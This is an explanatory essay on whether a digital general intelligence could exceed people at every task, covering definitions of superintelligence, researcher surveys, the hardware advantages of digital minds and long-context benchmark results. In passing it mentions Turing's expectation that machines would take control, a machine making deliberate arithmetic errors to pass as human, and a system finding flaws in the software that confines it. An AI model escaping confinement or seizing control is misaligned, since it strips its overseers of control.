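# Could a digital general intelligence outperform people at every task, and what would that mean for its goals?

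## What does it mean to exceed people at every task?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that performs at about the level of a typical person on most cognitive, as opposed to physical, tasks. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than people at virtually all tasks of human interest. Computers that are neither have long surpassed people in exact memory, calculation and speed. One argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, is that a machine with general human ability would keep these advantages and so would be more capable than people from the start.

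The capability gap is the difference in performance between an AI system and the people who use it, oversee it or compete with it. A gap is not alarming by itself. A pocket calculator outperforms its owner at long division, but nobody worries about this because a calculator does not pursue anything. The worry is about systems that choose actions to bring something about. Philosophers distinguish an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. If someone wants to visit a friend abroad, the visit is the final goal, and getting a ticket and the money to buy it are instrumental goals. Staying switched on could similarly be an instrumental goal for an AI system.

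An AI system has compatible goals if it could pursue them fully and still leave people able to live and act as they wish. Its goals need not be the same as theirs. For example, a system that cared only about proving theorems on the computers it already had would share almost no goals with people, but it would not get in their way. If it instead cared about proving as many theorems as possible, it might have a use for everyone else's computers and electricity.

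### Three readings of "every task"

"Better than people at everything" can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that the system scores higher than a person on average across many tasks. A stronger claim is that it outperforms a person at every task people care about, though it may do worse at others. The strongest is that it outperforms a person at every task. The invented scores below, each out of 100, show how much these readings can differ.

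| Task | Typical person | Best person at that task | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 40 | 90 | 100 |
| Recalling a long document | 30 | 85 | 95 |
| Translating a letter | 50 | 95 | 90 |
| Planning a week's work | 60 | 90 | 65 |
| Learning a new job over three months | 70 | 95 | 40 |
| Imitating human slips of memory | 80 | 85 | 60 |
| **Average** | **55** | **90** | **75** |

The system outscores the typical person on average, 75 to 55, but not at every task, because the person is better at learning a new job and at imitating human slips of memory. Hardly anyone needs slips of memory imitated, but employers care very much whether a worker can learn a job. The system therefore falls short even if we count only the tasks people care about.

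The average also depends on how much each task counts. Suppose that learning a new job matters ten times as much as any other task, a reasonable assumption for an employer who is hiring. The typical person's average then rises to 64 and the system's falls to 54, so the person is now ahead even though no score has changed.

This bears on the way some researchers define intelligence itself. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that first appeared in June 2026, take their bearings from a measure that two of the report's authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had proposed in 2007. The measure is a weighted average over every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

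Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over all computable environments μ, each with its own rule for rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves a task's weight. An agent could therefore do badly at a task with a long description and barely lower its total.

Genewein and colleagues use the formula as an illustration rather than literally. It presents intelligence as a continuum on which AGI and superintelligence are regions rather than points. They allow that one could restrict the tasks to those of current and future human interest. They also note that the measure may rise smoothly with computing power while the abilities of any actual system stay "jagged", well above people at some tasks and below them at others. A higher place on the continuum therefore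 means better average performance, and one has to examine individual tasks to know whether a system exceeds people at each one they care about.

### Better than which people?

Whether the system exceeds people depends on which of the table's two human columns it is compared with. It beats the typical person at four of the six tasks but the best person at only two, arithmetic and recall, and its average is 15 points below that of the best performers. No individual has all six of the best scores, which belong to up to six specialists, so a system that only matched them would already have a range that no human has ever had. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and above it at none, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their definitions of AGI and full superintelligence.

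Their AGI is "roughly as intelligent as a single human", meaning that it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman on many tasks, since current models are superhuman in many respects and fall short mainly in generality. The bar for superintelligence is far higher. Programs that excel in only one domain don't qualify, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a whole research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem. It should also need perhaps a tenth of their time or less.

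The experts in this thought experiment can use only the technology available in 2010. Fixing the date keeps the comparison meaningful, because people can do more as their tools improve. With a calculator, a typical person scores 100 in the first row of the table, which erases the machine's lead in arithmetic. If any future tool were allowed, people could never lose at any task, because they could always build a superintelligence first and have it do the task.

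Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition without any such date, which they call "human obsolescence". Under it, a system is superintelligent once it does as well alone as it does with a large group of people, so that human help adds nothing. They think this could be a much harder test if people can keep contributing to very strong systems for a long time. They prefer the fixed comparison, partly because the name "human obsolescence" is misleading. Even if people had no cognitive work left to add, somebody would still have to use the system for ends that people find worthwhile.

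A comparison between a superintelligence and an organisation should count the system's copies as well as the organisation's people. A single superintelligence, in the DeepMind report's sense, may consist of millions of copies that work in parallel. One copy might well outperform every individual engineer but still fall short of a firm of engineers. Whether all the copies together could outperform the firm is a separate question.

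Surveys of researchers have used other standards. Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed researchers in 2012 and 2013. Their questionnaire, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They also asked about a machine that surpasses any human, not just a typical one, but still only in most professions.

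### What the researchers were asked to imagine

The largest series of such surveys does use the word "every". Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines high-level machine intelligence as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and to consider whether such machines would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them.

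The survey's definition is stricter than DeepMind's in two ways. It covers every task rather than virtually all of them, and it requires the machine to be cheaper as well as better, so a machine that wrote better contracts than any lawyer but cost ten times as much would not qualify. It is looser in that the machine only has to outperform human workers, rather than a whole research field working for a decade, so a machine could meet the survey's definition and still do worse than ten thousand coordinated experts.

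Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an account in the Hungarian financial press, the researchers taken together gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The corresponding date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Each time, the date moved earlier by more years than had passed between surveys. Changes to the questionnaire do not explain the shift up to 2023, since almost all the questions in that round were identical to the earlier ones, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

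The 2023 round's date came from fitting smooth probability curves to the answers, then combining the curves. The combined curve was very wide, giving a 10% chance by 2027 but not reaching 50% until 2047. For this reason, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against reducing such forecasts to one year. It suggests pooling the questions about tasks and occupations and reporting two dates, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

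The sample is another weakness. About one in ten of the researchers contacted for the latest round replied. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers were also well over a year old when they were published, and AI systems had improved a great deal by then.

The survey result most relevant to the meaning of "every" is the gap between two dates. The date for even odds was 2042 for every task, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. This is hard to make sense of, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and if machines can do each task better and more cheaply in 2042, it is not obvious what remains for people to do. The survey team has no clear explanation either, and suggests that differences in definition and framing may play a part. Perhaps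 "every task" calls to mind a long list of separate tests, on which a very high average feels like success, while "every occupation" makes people think of nurses and plumbers and look for the exception. If so, the earlier date rests partly on the weakest of the three readings. The figures can't confirm this explanation, but they are a reason not to quote 2042 as the year in which experts expect machines to outperform people at every task.

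### From Turing to Bostrom

The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing saw that superhuman arithmetic could give the machine away, so he expected a machine built for the game to make deliberate mistakes in its sums. In his sample dialogue, the hidden player takes about half a minute over an addition and gets it wrong.

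A year later, in the lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing went beyond equality and said that once machine thinking had begun, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, he said, and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He expected them to take control at some stage. His reasoning is a short version of the argument here, that a machine that thinks as people do but lacks some of their limits does not remain their equal.

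In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can, and those can design better ones again. This argument requires superiority only at designing machines, so his definition is stronger than it has to be.

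Later definitions were less strict. Bostrom's wording from the 1990s described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted wisdom and skill with people among those fields, as well as creativity in science. That wording was still in use two decades later, when *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) quoted it from a survey by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote of performance that greatly exceeds that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The "all" of 1965 had thus become "practically every" and then "virtually all", limited to domains that interest people. Few of those who have tried to write a definition defend "every" in its strict sense.

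### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. General ability is possible in machines. Nothing about thinking confines it to brains.
2. Digital hardware lacks some of the brain's limits, among them limits on speed, on memory and on copying what one mind has learned into another.
3. A machine with general ability would therefore outperform people wherever those limits are what holds people back.
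4. Ability does not fix goals. A very capable system could in principle have almost any final goal, a claim that philosophers call the orthogonality thesis.
5. A mismatch of goals that does little harm between equals is dangerous across a large capability gap.

A machine with general human ability would be more capable than people, but its builders could not count on that capability to make its goals compatible with their own.

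The third premise supports "many tasks" but not "every task", for two reasons. First, a system can meet the definition of AGI by matching a typical person on *most* cognitive tasks and still be well below that level on the rest, like the system in the table that cannot learn a job. More speed and memory would not obviously fix such a weakness, since a system that learns the wrong lesson from its first month at work could learn the same wrong lesson a thousand times faster. Second, the premise applies only "wherever those limits are what holds people back". Where something else holds people back, a machine without the brain's limits may do no better than they do, and may even do worse. Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, gives the example of negotiation, where someone who is unable to give up everything the other side wants can be in a stronger position than someone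 who is able to.

Someone defending the word "every" would have to show that the machine has no weak spots left and that it has some source of advantage at each remaining task. The danger in the fifth premise requires much less. A system could be very bad at consoling the bereaved and still be better than the people responsible for it at finding security flaws in the software that confines it.

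## What does digital hardware offer that a brain cannot?

The argument's second premise is that digital hardware lacks some of the brain's limits. People usually support it with hardware figures, many of which come from a passage of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Hardly anyone disputes that computers are fast or that they store things exactly. It is harder to show that a system running on a computer shares these advantages. For example, a computer can store every word of a book while a language model running on it gives wrong answers about the book. It therefore matters how much each hardware advantage, whether in speed, memory, calculation or copying, improves the system's thinking.

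### Speed

A neuron, the brain's signalling cell, fires at most about 200 times a second. An ordinary processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review of how fast people take in and use information, notes that the average neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fires only a few times a second.

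The brain has low serial speed, meaning it is slow at carrying out steps that must follow one another. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second can't take much more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. People recognise a face in less than a second, so the brain must do it in about that many steps, with a vast number of neurons working in parallel. Many useful procedures can't be split into parts that run in parallel. In long division, for example, each digit of the answer depends on the remainder left by the digit before it. A person needs pen and paper for such a procedure, but a system with fast serial steps could run it within a single thought.

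Signals also travel more slowly in a brain. Axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry them at 120 metres per second or less, while light travels at 300 million. Bostrom turns this difference into a limit on size. Suppose that any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds. The message has half of that time for its journey, so in a brain it can cover

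120 m/s × 0.005 s = 0.6 m

A sphere 0.6 metres across is the largest body in which no two points are more than 0.6 metres apart. Its volume is about 0.113 cubic metres, more than eighty times that of a human brain, so slow signals alone don't explain why our brains are so small. Skull size and the energy neurons consume also matter.

For an electronic system with the same 10 milliseconds, Bostrom gives a limit of about 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet and far larger than anyone needs. Signals at the full speed of light would allow about 1.8 × 10^18 cubic metres. His figure corresponds to about 70% of that speed, which is roughly how fast light travels through glass fibre. At that speed, a signal crosses a data centre one kilometre wide in about five millionths of a second, a thousand times faster than the limit requires.

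It doesn't follow that a machine could think ten million times as fast as a person, because a processor core does only a handful of operations per cycle, while the brain has almost 100 billion neurons that can work at the same time. It would be fairer to compare total operations per second, but nobody knows that number for the brain. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) collects several estimates of what a computer would need to run a mind. Two, for a machine free to use any method that works, are 10^11 and 10^14 operations per second. A third, for an emulation (a program that copies a particular brain in all its relevant biological detail), ranges from 10^18 to 10^25. All of these estimates date from between 1997 and 2008.

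How fast a digital mind thinks on a given computer depends almost entirely on how efficient its software is. If a computer carries out 10^15 operations per second and the work spreads perfectly over its processors, it could run a mind that needs 10^11 operations per second to match human speed at 10,000 times that speed. A mind that needs 10^14 could run at ten times human speed, while an emulation that needs 10^18 would run a thousand times more slowly than the person it copied.

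Much of the raw speed advantage can disappear in practice, as it does in language models. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and normally has to finish each token before it can work out the next. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second, or about 75 English words, which is a plausible rate for a commercial service. The expert typist in Zheng and Meister's example writes two words a second, so the model is nearly forty times as fast, far short of ten million times. At this rate, a 2 GHz processor goes through 20 million cycles per token, largely because each token requires a huge number of multiplications with the model's weights, the billions of numbers it acquired in training.

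Models read much faster than they write because they can process a text's tokens in parallel. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can read several books in seconds. But writing speed can overstate how quickly a model answers, because many models write out their reasoning first. A model that needs 4,000 tokens of reasoning for a question takes 40 seconds to produce them at the rate above, while a person who knows the answer might need one second.

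### What a speed-up is worth

A machine that thought at 1,000 times human speed would get through a year of human thought in about 8.8 hours, roughly one working day. Sotala points out that even a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thinking time every year.

In *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, Sotala (2010) imagined far larger speed-ups, with systems that might think 25 years' worth of thoughts in about eight seconds, a hundred million times human speed. He reasoned that hardware powerful enough to emulate a brain in full might run a much leaner program. But he warned that computers have increasingly gained power by doing more things at once. Extra processors don't speed up a single train of thought unless they can divide the work between them.

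The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the standard formula for this in 1967. If a fraction f of a job can be divided among n processors and the rest can't, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

The formula also applies to a project that involves both thinking and waiting, for example for a delivery or for cells to grow in a dish. Here f is the share of the project's time spent thinking, and n is how many times faster the thinking becomes. If 10% of the time is spent waiting and the machine thinks 1,000 times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9.

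| Share of the project spent waiting | Speed-up from thinking 1,000 times as fast | Time for a project that used to take a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 8.8 hours |
| 1% | 91 | 4 days |
| 10% | 9.9 | 37 days |
| 50% | 2.0 | 6 months |

Thinking even faster would hardly help. If waiting makes up 10% of the time a person needs for a project, a machine that thinks a million times as fast would still finish it only about ten times as fast.

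Sotala also reports John Gustafson's well-known 1988 reply to Amdahl, that people with more computing power tend to take on larger problems. The part of the work they can divide grows, while the rest stays about the same. The same could be true of our project. It takes 37 days but needs only about eight hours of thinking, so the machine has more than a month to spare. It could analyse the last experiment more thoroughly, compare thousands of designs for the next one or work on something else. The table correctly shows when the project ends, but it leaves out whatever else the machine gets done in the meantime. How many experiments a machine could avoid by thinking harder is a separate question.

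Serial speed also matters when comparing digital hardware with an organisation. A company can do more at once by hiring more people, but as Sotala notes, this doesn't make any of them think faster. Ten thousand engineers can check ten thousand components in an afternoon, but they can't do much to speed up a problem that requires one person to follow a chain of reasoning for ten years.

### Memory

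People can keep only about four or five chunks in working memory at once. A chunk is anything the person treats as one unit, such as a familiar word or date. Long-term memory is much larger, but perhaps still small compared with a computer's. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult retains about a billion bits, a figure Bostrom uses. That is 125 megabytes, far less than a cheap smartphone can store.

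One reason for such a small total may be how slowly people take in information. Zheng and Meister estimate the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. They base this on how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task. A fast typist presses about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. In a memory contest, a record holder learned the order of a deck of cards, which has about 2^226 possible orders, in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. The measured rates range from about 5 for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so ten is a rough average over very different activities. All of these rates are tiny compared with the billion or so bits per second that reach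 the senses, and Zheng and Meister don't claim to know why the difference is so large.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Counting those would give a much higher rate. But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories, which are what matter for reading a report or learning a trade.

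At 10 bits per second, someone who was awake for 16 hours a day and lived to 80 would take in about 17 billion bits, or about two gigabytes. A memory stick could hold all of it. Landauer's billion bits would be about 6% of that total.

A larger working memory could change how a system thinks as well as how much it knows. Bostrom suggests it might let a mind grasp intuitively the complex relationships that people can only work through bit by bit. Someone comparing two 300-page contracts has to keep turning back, and may never have two conflicting clauses in mind at once. A mind that held both contracts in full might notice the conflict immediately.

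Current language models have two kinds of memory. The first is in the weights, and it is enormous. Genewein and colleagues point out that today's systems have memorised large parts of the internet. But ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so a model doesn't gain lasting skill from a day's work the way an employee does. The second is the context window, the amount of text or other input the model can take into account at one time, which is the closest thing it has to working memory. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long inputs, lists windows from 130,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 1.05 million for Gemini 3 Flash. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which would take 78 hours to read aloud at a comfortable 160 words a minute.

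A model that accepts a million tokens doesn't necessarily make good use of them, so its advantage over the four or five chunks a person can hold in working memory may be smaller than it looks. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts from 8,000 to a million tokens. It averaged each model's scores over lengths up to 128,000 tokens, then over all lengths up to a million. The second average was 24.3% lower for the typical model, 8.5% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, which held up best, and 60.5% lower for the worst.

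The losses on very long inputs depended heavily on the task. When models had to retrieve the right passage from a long text containing several similar ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 85 to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 88 to 47. GPT-5.2's fall was probably due in part to missing text, since *LOCA-bench* gives its window as 400,000 tokens and Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any text that didn't fit. Both models lost almost nothing on tasks that required picking up a pattern from many examples in the input, still scoring about 98.

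Other tests found similar problems, some of them at much shorter lengths:

- In *CorpusQA* (2026), where questions require information from across a large collection of documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80 points at 128,000 tokens to 51 at a million.
- *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Every one did worse on the longer input, with a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. Most also invented more answers about things that the documents never mentioned. For GLM 4.5 Air the rate of invention rose from about 3% to 12%.
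- In *CL-bench* (2026), models had to learn new material from their input and then apply it. Most solved between 25% and 35% of the tasks when the material was under 4,000 tokens long, but only 5% to 10% when it was over 32,000. Part of this drop is no fault of the models' memory, since there is simply more to learn from a longer text.

Many of the models in these tests are from 2025, and newer ones do better at simple recall. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with inputs of 512,000 tokens. These models were close to perfect on standard tests of finding a fact in a long text. They did far worse when they had to work out an answer that was not in the text by following a long series of changes. One task describes a game in which someone hides balls under cups and then repeatedly swaps the cups. Two others involve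 piles of coins and the orders in a simulated market. On these three tasks, the leading models often did about as well as a naive strategy such as guessing, or worse.

This is striking because the cup game requires so little memory. The player only has to know where the balls are now, however many swaps there have been. Yen and colleagues note that a person with enough time could solve all of their tracking tasks perfectly, though the person would presumably need written notes, because nobody can keep half a million tokens in mind either. But the model loses track of the balls even though the computer running it has stored every swap exactly.

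### Calculation

A processor can reliably add two twenty-digit numbers, but a language model may get the same sum wrong, even though it carries out billions of arithmetic operations to produce a single word.

A language model can get a sum wrong even though it runs on a processor that adds reliably. The processor uses its arithmetic to turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next token, and nothing in this process automatically passes the numbers in the question to the circuits that add. The model will be right only if training has given it a procedure for adding written digits. Similarly, people make mistakes in long division even though their neurons always obey the laws of physics.

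The way we write numbers makes the task harder. A model normally writes from left to right, while carrying goes from right to left. For example:

49,999,983 + 16 = 49,999,999
49,999,983 + 17 = 50,000,000

Changing the last digit of the second number changes the first digit of the answer, so the model has to work out the carrying before it writes anything. It has a limited number of steps for this, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers. Many models also split long numbers into groups of digits, and the groups in one number may not line up with those in the other.

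Models do better if they write out their working, since every token gives them another pass through the layers. But errors accumulate in long working. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, a calculation of 1,000 steps will be entirely right only about 37% of the time. The working can also become too long to finish. Yen and colleagues found that many models played the cup game by stepping through every swap. One, from the Qwen family, reached its token limit at item 817 on its list.

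Tool use avoids most of this. The model writes a formula or a short program, ordinary software runs it, and the result comes back as text in the context window. The arithmetic is then as exact as the processor's. But the model still has to call the tool when a calculation is needed, choose the right calculation and copy the numbers correctly. If it enters the wrong tax rate, for example, the software will return the wrong total.

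The models did poorly on the cup game, but Yen and colleagues had told them not to rely on code for the tracking tasks, and a few lines of code would solve the game. They wanted to know what models can do without such help, since many real situations are too loosely structured to turn into a program. For instance, someone reading a year of emails about a negotiation has to keep track of what each side has offered, withdrawn and hinted at, and it isn't obvious what program would do this. The test is therefore little evidence of how well a model with tools handles cups or coins, but it is more informative about work that requires keeping track of things when nobody can write down the rules.

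People have calculators too, so the machine's remaining advantage is how quickly it can take in and produce information. A list of 1,000 random six-digit numbers contains about 20,000 bits. A person taking in 10 bits per second would need 33 minutes just to read it. A model can read the list, write a program to analyse it and read the results in seconds.

### Copying

Current systems have the copying advantage more completely than the other three. According to figures that Sotala cites, raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and a person usually needs two or three decades to become capable of productive work. Once developers have trained an AI system, another copy costs only the hardware to run it on. Genewein and colleagues stress that the copy can include everything in the system's memory as well as its program. If a system has spent a week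 on a problem and has found two ways to continue, its operator can duplicate it and let each copy try one.

Companies that offer language models already train one set of weights and run many copies of it for different users. It can be hard to say how many systems there are. Derek Shiller, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, gives the example of one model on one group of chips that holds conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts these by the roles they fill rather than by the hardware. By "digital minds" he means AI systems that show certain outward traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, whether or not they have any experiences. He thinks there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, and that demand is more likely than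 computing power to limit their number. He calls the exercise speculative, with a plausible range that covers several orders of magnitude.

Operators can also pause a digital system for as long as they like and restart it exactly where it was. This is easy for a language model, because the weights and the text so far determine the state of a conversation. Someone who kept both could resume the conversation ten years later without losing anything. Sotala describes a stranger use, which the researcher Carl Shulman had suggested for emulated people. Someone could save a copy of a rested, motivated worker and go back to it whenever the working copy gets tired. Sotala also imagines a digital mind that tests changes on thousands of copies of itself over a long period and keeps only the versions that have improved.

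The most valuable thing to copy may be what a system has learned. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases every hour, so that each copy knows everything any of them learned in that hour. Suppose a new tax law takes 100 hours to learn. A million accountants would need 100 million hours in total to learn it, whereas one of a million copies of an AI system could study it for 100 hours and pass what it learned to the others.

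Current systems can share what they learn between copies during training, but mostly not afterwards. When developers train a large model, many chips process different examples at the same time. Each chip calculates how its examples would change the weights, and the chips combine these changes so that every copy learns from all the examples. Genewein and colleagues list this kind of sharing among the advantages of digital systems. Once the model is in use, if one copy finds a solution for a customer, the other copies don't have access to it unless someone trains the model on the record of that conversation or gives them notes to read. Digital hardware permits the hourly synchronisation Bostrom describes, but today's commercial language models don't work that way.

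Shared learning also has limits that better engineering may not remove. Bostrom points out that systems can exchange memories directly only if they store them in the same format. Genewein and colleagues add that a record of someone else's experience may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. For example, a doctor might give a drug only to patients who look frail, but not record who looked frail. A system that learned from these records might wrongly conclude that the drug kills people, because unlike the doctor, it wouldn't know that the patients who took it were already frail.

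Copies also share their faults. If a thousand copies of the same system check a bridge design using the same information, they are much more likely to all miss a mistake than a thousand different people are.

### How the lists of advantages compare

The lists by Sotala, Bostrom and the DeepMind team span 14 years. Sotala groups the advantages under hardware, self-improvement, cooperation and human handicaps. Bostrom lists five advantages of hardware and five of software, and the DeepMind team lists six in all. The table below sorts the advantages by subject. "In part" means that a list covers only one aspect of the subject.

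| Advantage | Sotala | Bostrom | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More processing at once | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Larger memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faster input and output | In part | In part | Yes |
| Moving to better hardware | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Exact copying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing what one copy has learned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom from fatigue | Yes | Yes | No |
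| Easy changes to the mind's design | Yes | Yes | No |
| Common goals among copies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Freedom from human biases | Yes | No | No |

The DeepMind list is shorter partly because it includes only advantages that grow as computers become more powerful. Genewein and colleagues discuss self-improvement elsewhere, as one route by which AGI might lead to superintelligence.

The older lists rely more on the idea that a digital mind would be easy to modify. Sotala acknowledges that nearly all of the advantages other than hardware and copying depend on it to some degree. This idea doesn't fit language models well. Genewein and colleagues are right that we know an AI system's full code, but in a language model most of what matters is in billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand. Developers can train the model further and see how it changes, but they usually can't find and correct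 the line that makes it bad at cup games.

It is doubtful for a similar reason that a digital mind would be free of human biases. Sotala suggested in 2012 that an artificial mind might never have them. This was more plausible before the leading systems learned from enormous amounts of human writing, from which they can pick up human errors as well as knowledge.

Sotala also reports an objection to the whole approach from the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who argued in 2010 that corporations, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AGI would make them stronger without changing their nature. Sotala replies that organisations benefit from working in parallel but not from faster serial thought, that they can't give their members new mental abilities, and that they become less efficient as they grow. The point about serial thought rests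 on a physical fact about neurons. The other two depend on how easy it turns out to be to redesign AI systems and how well large numbers of them work together.

### What the brain does better

The brain's clearest advantage is that it runs on very little power, roughly 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb. A single specialised chip of the kind that runs large language models can draw many hundreds of watts, and a large model needs several such chips. Suppose a machine with general human ability needed 10 kilowatts. Copying its software would cost almost nothing, but running a million copies would be expensive because they would need 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large power stations. A million human brains need 20 megawatts.

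The difference is smaller when measured by the energy used for a given piece of work, because a faster machine finishes sooner. If the 10-kilowatt machine worked forty times as fast as a person, it would do a 40-hour week's work in one hour and use 10 kilowatt-hours. The person's brain would use 0.8 kilowatt-hours over those 40 hours, not counting the energy used by the rest of the body or to heat the office.

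Some of the brain's efficiency may come from the way it computes. A digital computer represents everything as strings of zeros and ones, while an analog system uses a physical quantity directly, such as a voltage that rises and falls with the brightness of a light. Genewein and colleagues accept that analog computation could in principle need less energy, and add that digital systems have to convert signals whenever they interact with the physical world.

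People also learn from much less material. At 10 bits per second, a person can take in at most about 3.4 billion words in a lifetime, whereas developers train large language models on trillions.

This slow intake might even be useful. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by the AI researcher Neil Lawrence, who compares how much information a system can process internally with how much it can take in or put out. This ratio is very high in people. Because they can exchange so little information, they have to form deep models of the world and of one another, and to think in abstractions that convey a lot in a few words. A machine that can transmit an entire database has less need to work out what the data means, so it might never learn to, or it might form abstractions that people find hard to follow. Language models are some evidence against this, since training on human writing seems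 to give them many human concepts, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that will be enough.

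## Would progress stop at the human level?

Fast signals, large memories and exact copying give a digital mind advantages over a brain, but we can't tell from them how capable it would become. AI progress might slow or stop once systems match people, perhaps because the systems learn mostly from human writing.

There are three main arguments that progress would continue past the human level. The simplest is that a system with general human ability would exceed the human level from the start, because it would also have a computer's recall and calculation. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that people could improve whatever method had produced a human-level machine and use it to build a better one. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind argued that AI already exceeds the best people at some tasks, and that there is no known reason other tasks should be different.

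### Human ability plus a computer's

A system that reasoned about law as well as an average solicitor and remembered every judgment ever published would be a better lawyer than the solicitor. Similarly, today's models would keep their superhuman recall while their weaker abilities caught up.

One objection is that people already use computers. The solicitor can search a database of the same judgments, which seems to remove much of the machine's advantage, as a calculator does in arithmetic.

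The usual reply is that a built-in ability works at far higher bandwidth than a tool. Someone using a database has to put a question into words, type it and read the results. Suppose this takes 30 seconds, while a system with the same information in memory takes a tenth of a second. The person would lose only five minutes on a problem that requires ten lookups, but one that requires 10,000 would take them 83 hours, compared with 17 minutes for the system.

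People also have to know what to search for. A solicitor working on a software dispute is unlikely to look up a relevant shipping case from the 1870s. A system that had the case in memory might notice the resemblance without looking for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the DeepMind paper behind the third argument, suggests that AI systems could even have direct access to good representations of subjects that people don't grasp intuitively. For example, a biologist can get a prediction from AlphaFold but can't think with its representations of how proteins fold.

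This reply works better for recall than for calculation, since a language model also usually needs a tool for reliable arithmetic. Genewein and colleagues accept that faster computers would also benefit people, but think that AI systems would benefit disproportionately.

The combination argument therefore gives us good reason to expect the first AGI to outperform people at tasks that depend on knowing or processing a lot of information. But we can't tell from it whether the system's reasoning would ever get better than the solicitor's.

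### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tries to show that it would. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Extra speed alone doesn't count as extra intelligence. The argument has three premises:

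1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. All three premises assume that nothing prevents people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision not to build such systems could prevent this.

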